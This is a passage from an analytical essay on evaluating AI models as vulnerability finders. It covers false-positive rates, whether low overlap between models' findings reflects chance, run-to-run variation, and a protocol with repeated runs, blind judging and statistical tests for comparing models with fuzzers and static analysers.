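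The false reports were a bigger problem. clearbluejar read Gemma's 30 findings and judged one to be real, a fault unrelated to the known bug. At the same number of findings per line, a scan of all 7.5 million lines would produce about 11,000 findings, far more than the hundreds that Fort reported. Fort used a different model, though, and models may flag code that handles network requests more often than the rest of the kernel. johnfn's prediction was close for these two models.

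The extra filter has the same model judge whether an attacker could reach each suspected bug. It cut the 30 findings to five, and kept the known bug in all five separate trials. But clearbluejar describes the five remaining findings as cases where the code is safe on closer reading, which suggests that the filter removed the one real bug among the 30.

A better model can also reduce false reports. Cloudflare tunes its harnesses to over-report so that they miss fewer bugs. It still found Mythos Preview's reports noticeably better than those of other models, with fewer hedged claims and clearer steps to reproduce each bug. None of these tests ran Mythos Preview in AISLE's scanner, so they can't show how much of Mythos Preview's advantage a better system could replace.

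### Ten vulnerable functions in 10,000

False reports are such a problem in a large search because most code is harmless. Let *p* be the share of functions that are vulnerable, *r* a model's recall and *f* its false-positive rate (the share of harmless functions flagged). Then:

precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, and a model flags all 10. Each of the other 9,990 functions that it also flags is a false report.

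| False-positive rate | Real bugs reported | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 10 | 6,660 | 0.15% |
| 10% | 10 | 999 | 1% |
| 1% | 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 10 | 50% |

With a false-positive rate of two thirds, as in Fort's control, the 10 real bugs would be mixed in with 6,660 false reports. Checking them all would take one person well over a year at 25 minutes per report, roughly the time Li and colleagues needed to explain a wrong warning. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would take a little over a week.

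In a search like this, a low false-positive rate can matter more than perfect detection. A model that found only five of the 10 bugs but had a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 33%, compared with 9% for a model that found all 10 at a rate of 1%. But the first model would miss five bugs, so a team with time to check the second model's 110 reports might still prefer the second.

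Two thirds is a pessimistic figure for ordinary code, because most functions do nothing that looks as dangerous as the fixed FreeBSD function. That function still copies network data into a small buffer, and it differs from the vulnerable version by only a few lines.

*Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference for a small model that scores functions instead of writing about them. AUC is the chance that the model scores a vulnerable function higher than a harmless one, and guessing would give 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.73 against ordinary harmless functions, but only 0.56 against fixed versions of the vulnerable ones.

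clearbluejar's first run also points to a lower rate than two thirds. One real bug in 30 findings is a precision of about 3%, which in the example above would correspond to a false-positive rate of about 3%. That is still high enough to produce 290 false reports.

Running a model several times and keeping only the bugs it reports every time helps only if its mistakes vary from run to run. If each run had an independent two-thirds chance of a false alarm, all three runs would be wrong about 30% of the time. In Fort's control, three of the six models were wrong in all three runs, so this rule would not have helped them. A filter works better if it adds information, for instance by running the program or checking which other functions call the suspicious one.

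De Wachter and colleagues use their small model to rank suspicious places in code for review, rather than to decide whether the code is vulnerable. Simple programs first pick out these places, such as code that resembles a recently fixed bug. In a test on 75 known vulnerabilities, the vulnerable function ranked in the top 25 in its project 21% of the time, only 1.4 times as often as in a random order.

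Even so, their search of more than 4,000 projects led to 187 confirmed memory-safety bugs. The search used no leading commercial model, but stronger coding agents and people checked the candidates. This shows that a small model can help decide what to read first, but not that it can replace a stronger model in judging which candidates are real bugs.

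## Three models on the same code: is low overlap a difference between models?

In November 2026 the security company Echo ran three leading models on the same code and reported that they found almost entirely different bugs. In the company's announcement, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), an Echo researcher concludes that asking which model is best is the wrong question. Echo sells a product that runs several models, so this conclusion suits its business.

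### From 446 findings to 121 issues

The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each searched the same versions of two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, with the same harness and validation process. Each model ran only once per project, according to *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026).

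The three models produced 446 findings. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo then removed repeated reports, unreachable issues, documented behaviour and false positives, leaving 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model each, 20 by two models, and one by all three. Before the filtering, all three models had agreed on eight.

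The search cost about $303 with Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Mythos 5.1 had the most validated findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the most on one project, and GLM-5.3 found valid issues that the other two missed.

The models rated 55 of the 121 issues as high or critical. Echo tried to exploit all 55. It confirmed 31 as high severity, found 11 that worked but did less damage than the model reported, and could not get the other 13 to work. Echo's announcement says that only 26% of findings were confirmed as severe, but this divides the 31 by all 121 issues, including those that no model rated high or critical. The researcher told Smith that 31 of 55, or 56%, is the fairer figure.

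GLM-5.3 wrote the tests for all three models' findings, although Echo considered it the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit. Some of the 13 failures may therefore be real bugs for which GLM-5.3 could not write a working test. Echo does not describe any such tests for the other 66 issues, so the 121 are not all confirmed bugs.

Low overlap can also come from disagreement about what counts as a bug. GLM-5.3 rated one flaw in the JavaScript package as critical and Mythos 5.1 rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. Echo's validation rated it low. All three models found the flaw, but a count of reported vulnerabilities would include it for only two of them.

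### What chance alone would produce

Suppose that the three models are equally good and have no specialities. The code contains *N* bugs, and each model finds each bug with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. For exactly one model to find a bug, one must succeed and two must fail, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*)². Any of the three could be the one that succeeds, so the total probability is three times that. The other cases work in the same way:

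| Bug found by | Expected number | With *N* = 288 and *p* = 1/6 | Echo's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one model | 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × *N* | 100 | 100 |
| Exactly two models | 3*p*²(1 − *p*) × *N* | 20 | 20 |
| All three models | *p*³ × *N* | 1.3 | 1 |
| No model | (1 − *p*)³ × *N* | 167 | Unknown |

This calculation doesn't depend on the models being different. Three runs of a single model could have produced Echo's result if each run found a random sixth of the bugs.

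The match is less impressive than it looks, because the values of *p* and *N* come from Echo's own numbers. Dividing the second formula by the first gives *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and setting this equal to 20/100 makes *p* one sixth. *N* then has to be 288 for the first row to come to 100. Only the third row is a real check, and a weak one, since any result from zero to three would have fitted about as well. (The 167 undiscovered bugs are an estimate of the same kind as capture-recapture, and just as unreliable.)

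A recall of one sixth is realistic for current models. *DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) tested 25 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 231 known vulnerabilities in one program. The best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol on a very high setting, found 30.7%, and 20 of the 25 found less than 20%. Ubl and Dodds work for Vercel, which sells access to many models and so has little reason to understate what they can do.

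Semgrep's figures are similar. Its *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* gives a recall of 13.9% for Mythos and 24.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on vulnerabilities that let one user reach another's data. Its *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* puts GLM-5.3 and variants of another model between 13% and 17%.

Two runs with such low recall should overlap little. If each finds a share *p* of the bugs at random, their expected overlap is *p* ÷ (2 − *p*), which is 9% for a recall of one sixth and 33% for a recall of one half. Pairs of Echo's models overlapped by about 9% on average.

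### Other explanations that fit

The chance calculation does not show that the models are the same. Suppose instead that the code has 200 bugs and that each bug suits one of the three models, which finds it half the time, while the other two each find it a tenth of the time. On average, 99 bugs would be found by only one model, 19 by exactly two, and one by all three. These models have strong specialities, but their results would be practically the same as Echo's.

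The models could also differ in how many bugs they find but not in which kinds. If they found 25%, 15% and 10% of 288 bugs at random, we would expect 103 bugs to be found by only one model, 19 by two and 1 by all three. Although the best model would find two and a half times as many bugs as the worst, this split would hardly change. Mythos 5.1's higher total suggests that Echo's models did differ in this way, though each ran only once.

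Bugs also differ in difficulty, which would make three runs of one model overlap more than the simple calculation predicts. Suppose a fifth of the 288 bugs are easy, and each run finds half of the easy bugs and one in twelve of the rest. The average recall is still one sixth, but we would now expect 70 bugs to be found by one run, 26 by two and 7 by all three. If real bugs are this uneven and the models' recall is about one sixth, Echo's result would be evidence that the models have different strengths.

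Echo also points out that no model came first on every project. With three equally good models and three projects, one model would win all three only one time in nine. The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026) reports that Kouliaridis and colleagues tested 11 models on four benchmarks and found none that was best on all four. With 11 equally good models, the chance of one winning all four would be 1 in 1,331. We would therefore expect no overall winner even if the models had no specialities.

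Mythos 5.1 was the only model to find one of Echo's bugs, which crashes a program that adds files to an archive. According to Echo's researcher, GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked at it while searching for a different kind of attack. This seems to be more direct evidence of a difference between models, but it comes from a single run of each. GLM-5.3 might open a different file next time, just as Gemma 4 31B missed the FreeBSD bug once and then found it in every repeat.

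### The missing control

To find out whether the models really find different bugs, Echo would have to run each model several times and compare its runs with each other. The table shows the results this control would give in two of the examples above: 288 bugs that each model has a one-in-six chance of finding, and 200 bugs that are each easier for one particular model to find.

| | No specialities | Strong specialities |
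|---|---|---|
| Three different models, one run each: bugs found once, twice, three times | 100, 20, 1 | 99, 19, 1 |
| One model, three runs: bugs found once, twice, three times | 100, 20, 1 | 57, 29, 8 |
| Overlap between two different models | 9% | 9% |
| Overlap between two runs of one model | 9% | 24% |
| New bugs from adding a different model to one run | 40 | 39 |
| New bugs from running the same model again | 40 | 29 |

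The rows about different models are nearly identical in the two columns, so comparing different models can't distinguish the two cases, however careful Echo's design is. The rows about repeated runs differ clearly. Two models probably find different bugs if their findings overlap much less than those from two runs of the same model, but there is no sign of this if the overlap is about the same.

Unequal recall complicates this reading because it can lower overlap. If one model finds 60 bugs and another finds 20 of those 60, their overlap is 33%, even though the second model finds no new bugs. The last two rows avoid this problem because they show marginal gain.

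If Echo had run each model three times on each project, it would have had nine pairs of runs from the same model and 27 from different models per project. At Echo's prices, the six extra runs would have cost about $710, and there would have been more findings to check.

Echo's researcher also told Smith that running another model on the same code will very likely find bugs the first one missed. This is probably true whether or not the models have different specialities, but a second run of the first model would probably find some too. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* recommends a second model on similar grounds, after a test in which only two of 53 categories of vulnerability were caught by all four models. Those counts do not show whether a different model adds more than a second run of the same one.

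The price difference may be a better argument for adding a model. A second run of Mythos 5.1 costs $303, which would pay for about ten runs of GPT-5.6 Sol or nearly 14 of GLM-5.3. Even if the models had no specialities, a team might find more vulnerabilities per dollar with the cheaper ones, provided it could check their extra false reports.

### How much one model varies from run to run

Snyk (2026) published the most detailed measurement of this variation. It ran five setups of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications, with the same prompt and harness throughout. Snyk, which sells a static analyser called Snyk Code, then divided the models' findings into those that matched one of the analyser's 44 findings and those that did not.

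The findings that matched the analyser's were stable across runs. Counting each setup separately, the models made 158 of these, and 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. The models also reported 161 things that the analyser had not. Only 22 of these (14%) appeared in all five runs, and about half (80) appeared in just one.

Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. A finding matched if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong file, so a model could get credit five times for reporting that type in five different places. An unmatched finding counted as new if even one line number changed. The true gap in stability is probably smaller than 85% against 14%.

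Findings repeated across runs could be wrong, and unmatched findings could be real. In all 25 runs on one application, the models reported an SQL injection in a function that prints the database command without running it. In all 25 runs on another, they reported an SQL injection that Snyk's analyser had missed and that Snyk considers likely to be real.

Snyk's counts also allow a rough comparison with Echo's. Choosing three of the five runs at random gives the expected split for three runs of the same setup:

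| | Found once | Found twice | Found three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo: three different models | 83% | 17% | 1% |
| Snyk: three runs of one Claude setup, unmatched findings only | 55% | 22% | 23% |

Even on the least stable findings, repeated runs of a Claude model agreed far more often than Echo's three models did with one another. This is some evidence that Echo's models do find different bugs. But the largest of Snyk's applications has under 400 lines of code, so a model can read all of it in every run. One of Echo's Java libraries has more than 80,000 lines, so two runs of the same model could easily examine different files.

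Larger programs seem to produce more variation. Results varied widely from run to run in both Semgrep's 2025 test on web applications and AFuzz's repeated searches of V8. The security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing, reports that combining the three runs substantially improved coverage for most models. PentesterLab also describes an experiment in which Anthropic had agents search 15 open-source projects, either sharing a forum or working separately. The two approaches found surprisingly few of the same vulnerabilities, so low overlap can come from how agents divide a search as well as from the model.

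The amount of variation also depends on the model. In Snyk's test, Claude Opus 4.6 on a medium setting reported five unmatched findings, and every one appeared in at least two runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same setting reported 60, of which 37 appeared in only one run. A tester therefore can't assume that one model's variation applies to the others.

Showing that two models differ on a single bug takes many runs. In Vidoc's test on the OpenBSD bug, Claude Opus 4.6 found it in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none of its three. If the two models were equally likely to find it, three successes in six runs would still all come from the same model one time in ten. TrustedSec's *Benchmarking self-hosted LLMs for offensive security*, which measured attacks on a practice website, used 100 attempts per task because, with only ten, success rates of 10% and 30% differ by just two successes.

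Vercel may already have the data to determine whether low overlap is a difference between models on a larger program. Ubl and Dodds ran their benchmark three times and published the median results. For each model, they could also publish how many of the 231 vulnerabilities it found in one, two and three of its runs, along with the overlap between models. They keep the program secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers, and these counts would not reveal it.

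## A protocol for a fair comparison

None of the comparisons so far ran an old model, a new model, static analysers and a fuzzer on the same code. Much of the advice on running such a test comes from fuzzing researchers, because they have long had to show that new fuzzers beat old ones. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. It recommended repeating runs, using statistical tests, choosing a range of programs with known bugs, counting bugs rather than crashes, and running each fuzzer for at least 24 hours.

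Many researchers did not follow this advice. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that 63% used no statistical test and 23% did not compare the new fuzzer with a relevant rival or with the fuzzer it was based on.

Böhme, in *Adversarial Benchmarking*, a keynote talk from 2026, blames this partly on a preference for strong results among both researchers and reviewers. One remedy is preregistration, in which reviewers accept or reject the design of an experiment before anyone runs it. This delays the start, but it would stop a company from choosing the score on which its own product comes first. With the design fixed in advance, a comparison of AI models and existing tools could follow seven steps:

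1. Fix one snapshot of each program.
2. Choose the arms.
3. Give every arm the same budget of money and time.
4. Run every arm several times.
5. Merge findings that have the same root cause.
6. Have judges who don't know the source of a finding decide whether it is real.
7. Publish the result for every bug, arm and run.

### The code and the arms

Every arm searches the same snapshots, and nobody fixes a bug in them until the test ends. This prevents any arm from gaining an advantage by going first, as ZeroPath did on curl. A recent version of each program is best, because its bugs are less likely to be in the models' training data. Testers should also cut off internet access and remove the version history, which can contain clues to past or later fixes. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), a study of AI agents on 33 open-source projects, each agent received a fresh copy of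 the code without this history.

The harness and the model version need to stay the same throughout the comparison too. Park and Yun noticed that updates to Claude Code could change how their agents behaved. All of this requires little work beyond getting each program to build, which may take a few hours.

The result of a comparison can depend on which programs are tested. Klees and colleagues compared AFL, a widely used fuzzer, with AFLFast, a modified version. AFLFast usually found more crashes in three utilities for handling compiled programs, but had no significant advantage on FFmpeg or an image converter. Testers can avoid favouring one model or tool by drawing programs at random from a long list.

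Comparisons also need enough programs. The median paper in Klees and colleagues' review used seven real programs. They considered this too few and suggested that 25 might be closer to the right number. *In Bugs We Trust* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divided the programs in Google's FuzzBench benchmark into random halves and ranked fuzzers by the bugs they found in each half. The two rankings agreed only weakly, even though each fuzzer had run 20 times on every program.

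No single pair of arms can answer all the questions people ask about a new model, so the test needs several:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Old and new model in the same harness | The effect of changing only the model |
| Old and new model, each in its own best harness | What a user gains by upgrading both |
| New model and tuned static analysers | Whether the model could replace the analysers |
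| New model and a fuzzer with good entry points | Whether the model could replace the fuzzer |
| New model and everything already in use, combined | What the model adds |

The combined arm needs no extra runs, because testers can merge the results of the other arms. Schloegel and colleagues showed the value of changing only one part in their test of DARWIN, a fuzzer that learns how to change its inputs. When they replaced the learning with random choices, they found no significant difference in the code the fuzzer reached.

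A weak baseline can make a new system look good. The FuzzJIT paper reported that its fuzzer for JavaScript engines covered up to 33% more code than Fuzzilli, which Google later compared with Big Sleep. When Schloegel and colleagues repeated the test, FuzzJIT covered 2% to 12% less code than Fuzzilli. They suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli.

Ideally, each arm should have an expert who wants it to win and sets it up, and every expert should have the same limit on working hours. The experts should tune their systems on programs outside the test, so that they don't fit them to the test's bugs.

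The fuzzer also needs suitable starting files. AFLFast found over 1,000 crashes in nm, a program that lists the names in compiled code, when it started from an empty file, but 24 when it started from a small valid one. Testers should therefore try several sets of starting files and publish them. This preparation will probably take an engineer several days for each arm, and longer for a fuzzer if the programs lack good entry points.

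### Budgets and repeated runs

The money budget should cover model fees, computing and the time engineers spend on setup. In four of the papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, the new fuzzer had preparation time that did not count towards its time limit. A harness that maps the code before the model starts would gain the same advantage if testers counted only the model's fees. Prices change, so testers should also publish the processor hours and the amount of text each model read and wrote.

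A time limit is also necessary, because a tool can be cheap to run and still take weeks. The limit affects which arm wins. In one of Klees and colleagues' experiments on nm, the median number of crashes after six hours was four for AFLFast and none for AFL. After 24 hours, AFL was ahead by 14 to eight. Testers should therefore record when each arm found each bug and what the run had cost by then. This takes almost no extra work, and it lets a team with a tenth of the budget see which arm would have been best for it.

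Repeated runs are necessary because comparing single runs can rank two tools in the wrong order. On nm, one AFL run found about 1,200 crashes and one AFLFast run found about 800, but over 30 runs AFL's median was 400 and AFLFast's was close to 1,250. Fixing the random numbers a fuzzer uses doesn't eliminate this variation. In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing* (2026), Zhang, Malmain and colleagues explain that tiny differences in timing can lead a fuzzer to choose different inputs, after which two runs diverge.

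Three runs per arm are too few for the usual statistical test on totals, which ranks the runs from best to worst. With three runs each, as in Vidoc's comparison of models, all of one arm's runs would rank above all of the other's one time in ten, even if the arms were equally good. With five runs each, this would happen less than one time in 100.

Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for fuzzers. Ten 24-hour runs on each of 20 programs, on one processor core each, would take 4,800 core-hours, or about two days on a 96-core server. Model runs cost much more to repeat, and Park and Yun could not afford enough of them for statistical confidence. But repetition makes comparisons between models more precise too. On a test of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a comparison between two models at 4 percentage points,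 or one to two points if testers average over repeated runs.

Five runs per model would be a reasonable compromise. Testers could also compare some runs of the old model with its other runs, where any difference must be due to chance. If one group clearly outperforms the other, something is wrong with the comparison method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a check of this kind.

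### From findings to confirmed bugs

Merging findings by root cause can completely change the result. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 inputs that crashed cxxfilt, a program that makes names in compiled C++ code readable. AFL's own method of removing duplicates had classed all of these inputs as unique. They then tested the inputs on 812 later versions to see which fix stopped each crash, and found that nine fixes stopped nearly all of the crashes.

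Grouping the crashes by the functions running at the time worked better, but still produced 595 groups for the nine bugs. About 16% of these groups also contained crashes from more than one bug, so this method can miss bugs as well as overcount them. AFLFast had far more "unique" crashes than AFL but found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference was not statistically significant.

Newer tests can have the same problem. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) gives models credit for bugs that its designers did not expect, which is better than counting only known ones. However, it counts distinct crash signatures, and one bug may produce several.

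A better rule counts two findings as the same bug if one minimal fix removes both. It works for logic bugs too, if someone writes a test that shows the wrong behaviour. Writing these fixes and tests could take hours per bug, but developers will need most of them anyway.

Judges then decide whether each merged finding is real. A long, confident explanation would reveal that a finding came from a model, so someone outside the judging panel should rewrite every finding in the same short format. Two judges should assess each finding separately, with a third to settle disagreements. At the end, testers can ask the judges to guess which arm produced each finding. If they guess no better than chance, the rewriting hid the source.

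Developers' opinions of the reported vulnerabilities should count as well. Schloegel and colleagues traced 339 CVEs claimed in 35 papers and found that developers had fixed or acknowledged only 43%. One paper on a JavaScript fuzzer claimed seven vulnerabilities in major browser engines, but the engines' developers had rejected all seven.

If a static analyser produces tens of thousands of warnings, judges could read all its warnings in functions where another arm of the comparison reported something, and a random sample of the rest. The judges can then estimate from the sample how many other real bugs the analyser found.

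### A worked example with 138 bugs

Suppose testers follow these steps on 20 projects. They run the old and new models five times each in the same harness, and count a bug as found by a model if any of its five runs reports it. They treat the existing tools, a set of static analysers and a fuzzer, as one arm of the comparison. The pooled ground truth contains 138 confirmed bugs. The old model finds 80 of them and the tools find 60, but both find 40 of the same bugs, so together they find 100.

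The new model found 120 bugs. The old model had also found 70 of them, another 12 were otherwise found only by the tools, and no other arm found the remaining 38. A company might announce any of the following figures:

| Claim | Number | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs the new model found | 120 | 70 + 12 + 38 |
| Net gain over the old model | 40 | 120 − 80 |
| Bugs found by the new model and not by the old one | 50 | 12 + 38 |
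| Marginal gain over the old model and tools combined | 38 | 138 − 100 |

All four figures are correct, but a team that already uses the old model and the tools would find 38 more bugs by adding the new model, less than a third of the headline number. The new model also misses 10 bugs that the old one found, so replacing the old model would give different results from using both.

To show what a team would lose by dropping an arm, testers must publish which arms found each bug. Suppose that the tools found four of the 10 bugs that only the old model had over the new one. The full breakdown is then:

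| Found by | Bugs |
|---|---|
| New model only | 38 |
| Old model only | 6 |
| Tools only | 8 |
| Both models, but not the tools | 34 |
| New model and tools, but not the old model | 12 |
| Old model and tools, but not the new model | 4 |
| All three | 36 |
| Total | 138 |

A team using the new model, the old model and the tools would lose six bugs if it dropped the old model, eight if it dropped the tools, and 18 if it kept only the new model. These losses can't be worked out from the totals of 120, 80 and 60. Similarly, *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 Fuzzing Track* (2025) points out that two fuzzers can cover equal amounts of code with almost no overlap.

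The published table should also list each bug's type, language and project, along with the runs that found it. Böhme recommends drawing a "map of effectiveness" that shows the conditions under which each system does best. For example, LibFuzzer would have beaten every other fuzzer on FuzzBench if the programs had been smaller. A similar map might show that nearly all of the new model's 38 unique finds are logic bugs, which would matter little to a team that cares only about memory safety.

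### Testing whether the gain is luck

McNemar's test compares two models on the same bugs. Bugs that both models found, or both missed, give no information about which model is better, so the test uses only the bugs that one model found and the other missed. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the test to compare results on the same 164 programming problems under different instructions.

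Let *b* be the number of bugs that the new model found and the old one missed, and *c* the number that the old model found and the new one missed. In the example, *b* is 50 and *c* is 10:

(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (50 − 10)² ÷ 60 = 26.7

If the models were equally good, each of the 60 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the result would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20. Here the result is 26.7. The exact chance of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 10, in either direction, would be about one in six million.

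Detecting smaller differences takes much more data. If a new model really wins 60% of disagreements, testers need about 190 disagreements to have an 80% chance of passing the 3.84 threshold. They can calculate this before the test to decide how many programs to include.

However, bugs in the same project are not independent, just as repeated exploits of the same two Firefox bugs were not. A model that understands one image format well may find 30 bugs in a single image library, but McNemar's test counts them as 30 independent pieces of evidence.

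Resampling whole projects solves most of this problem. A computer draws 20 projects at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, so some projects appear two or three times and others not at all. It adds up the new model's net gain across the projects drawn, then repeats both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the totals gives a range for the net gain.

The table shows two ways the same 60 disagreements could be spread across the 20 projects. In a project with a score of 3–0, the new model found three bugs that the old one missed, and the old model found none that the new one missed.

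| | Gain spread across projects | Gain mostly in one project |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in each project | Ten projects 3–0, ten projects 2–1 | One project 32–0, nine projects 2–0, ten projects 0–1 |
| Total disagreements | 50–10 | 50–10 |
| McNemar's test | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Net gain | 40 | 40 |
| Range after resampling projects | 32 to 48 | −2 to 109 |

McNemar's test can't distinguish these cases. In the right-hand column, the old model is ahead in ten of the 20 projects. Without the one large project, the score would be 18–10, for a McNemar statistic of only 2.3. The range includes zero, so this test would not show that the new model is generally better, only that it is much better on one project.

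Such grouping can have a large effect. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, notes that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated answers to the same question. Resampling takes a few seconds of computing, but with only four or five projects to draw from, the range it gives would be unreliable.

### False alarms and the cost of each bug

A model that finds more bugs may also waste more of its users' time. Suppose that each arm in the example spent its full $10,000 budget, and that checking a report takes 20 minutes of an expert's time at $120 an hour, or $40. After duplicates are merged, the results might be:

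| | Old model | New model | Existing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct reports | 200 | 160 | 600 |
| Confirmed bugs | 80 | 120 | 60 |
| False-positive share | 60% | 25% | 90% |
| Cost of running the arm | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of checking its reports | $8,000 | $6,400 | $24,000 |
| Cost per confirmed bug | $225 | $137 | $567 |

The new model costs $137 per confirmed bug, but a team that already has the other two arms would pay $16,400 for 38 extra bugs, or about $432 each. Some of those 38 might also have turned up in another $10,000 of runs with the old model. If a second set of five runs added 15 bugs, the new model's advantage over those extra runs would be 23 bugs rather than 38.

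The 20 minutes comes from *Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026), which puts the time to check one finding at 15 to 20 minutes. Leano writes for Xint, which sells an AI bug finder, and reports a false-positive share below 25%. The share was 18% for the cryptographic library OpenSSL, where Xint's tool flagged 411 possible vulnerabilities. Xint's researchers tested only the 17 that the tool rated critical, and three of those were false positives.

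Leano acknowledges that the share could differ at other severities. Even for critical findings, three failures out of 17 are compatible with a true share between about 6% and 41%. Judging a random sample from each severity level would give a better estimate for all 411 findings.

In the example, checking the reports would cost more than running the arms. If no two arms made the same mistake, there would be 838 distinct reports. Two judges, each spending 20 minutes per report, would need about 560 hours in total. That would cost $67,000, compared with $30,000 to run the three arms. Testers with less money should judge random samples of the reports rather than drop the blind judging.

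### Unpatched bugs, restricted models and shared harnesses

Testers can't publish the details of a bug before developers have fixed it, so outsiders can't check the results at first. The wait can last for years. Of the 339 CVEs that Schloegel and colleagues traced, 88 still had no public details, although all 88 dated from before 2023.

Testers could publish the full table immediately, with code numbers in place of the names of bugs and projects. Readers could then repeat the statistics, including the resampling, and attackers would not learn which projects have unfixed bugs. Testers could also publish a cryptographic hash of each report, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents but changes if anyone alters them. They should add random text to each report before hashing it, so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess. After a fix or an agreed deadline, they would release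 the report, and anyone could check that it matched the hash. In the meantime, an independent security team could review a random sample of the reports in confidence.

Restricted models such as Mythos Preview are harder to test because outsiders usually have no access to them, or only to versions with safeguards. A company could run the test itself on terms set by outsiders. The outsiders would choose the projects after the company had fixed the model version, supply the shared harness and receive the logs of every run. Agreeing on the number of runs in advance would stop the company from running the model ten times and reporting only the best five.

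This still requires some trust, because the company controls the computers. A body with its own access, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could run the test more credibly and publish the results without giving anyone else access to the model.

A shared harness may also favour the model it was built around. Running both models in both harnesses would reveal this. Suppose that the 80 and 120 bugs in the example came from a harness built around the new model, and that the old model's own harness gives 90 and 110:

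| | Old model | New model | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness built around the new model | 80 | 120 | 40 |
| Harness built around the old model | 90 | 110 | 20 |

The new model wins in both harnesses, so its lead can't come only from the choice of harness, but the size of its lead depends heavily on that choice. Testers should then report a gain of 20 to 40 bugs rather than a single number. The extra runs would double the cost of running the models from $20,000 to $40,000 and produce more reports to judge. If the new model won in one harness and lost in the other, users would learn which combination to choose, but the test would not show that either model was better in general.
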